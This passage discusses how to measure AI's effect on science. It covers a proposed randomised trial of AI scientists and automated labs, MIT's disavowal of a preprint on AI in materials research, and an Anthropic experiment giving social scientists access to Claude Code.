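To learn whether reasoning or laboratory capacity matters more, somebody would have to vary both. A funder could randomly assign similar laboratories to receive an AI scientist, extra automated experiments, both or neither, and count the findings that other groups later confirm. A widely discussed preprint by Aidan Toner-Rodgers of MIT, on how an AI tool changed the output of a company's materials scientists, can't be used as evidence. According to an editor's note on Quanta Magazine's *What Happens When AI Starts To Ask the Questions?* (2025), MIT reviewed the work and has "no confidence in the provenance,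 reliability or validity of the data".

In early 2026, Anthropic surveyed 1,260 quantitative social scientists as the first stage of a randomised experiment that gives some researchers access to Claude Code. The experiment should show how coding agents affect the work of researchers whose data are already on a computer. Nobody has announced an equivalent experiment for laboratories that work with physical samples.
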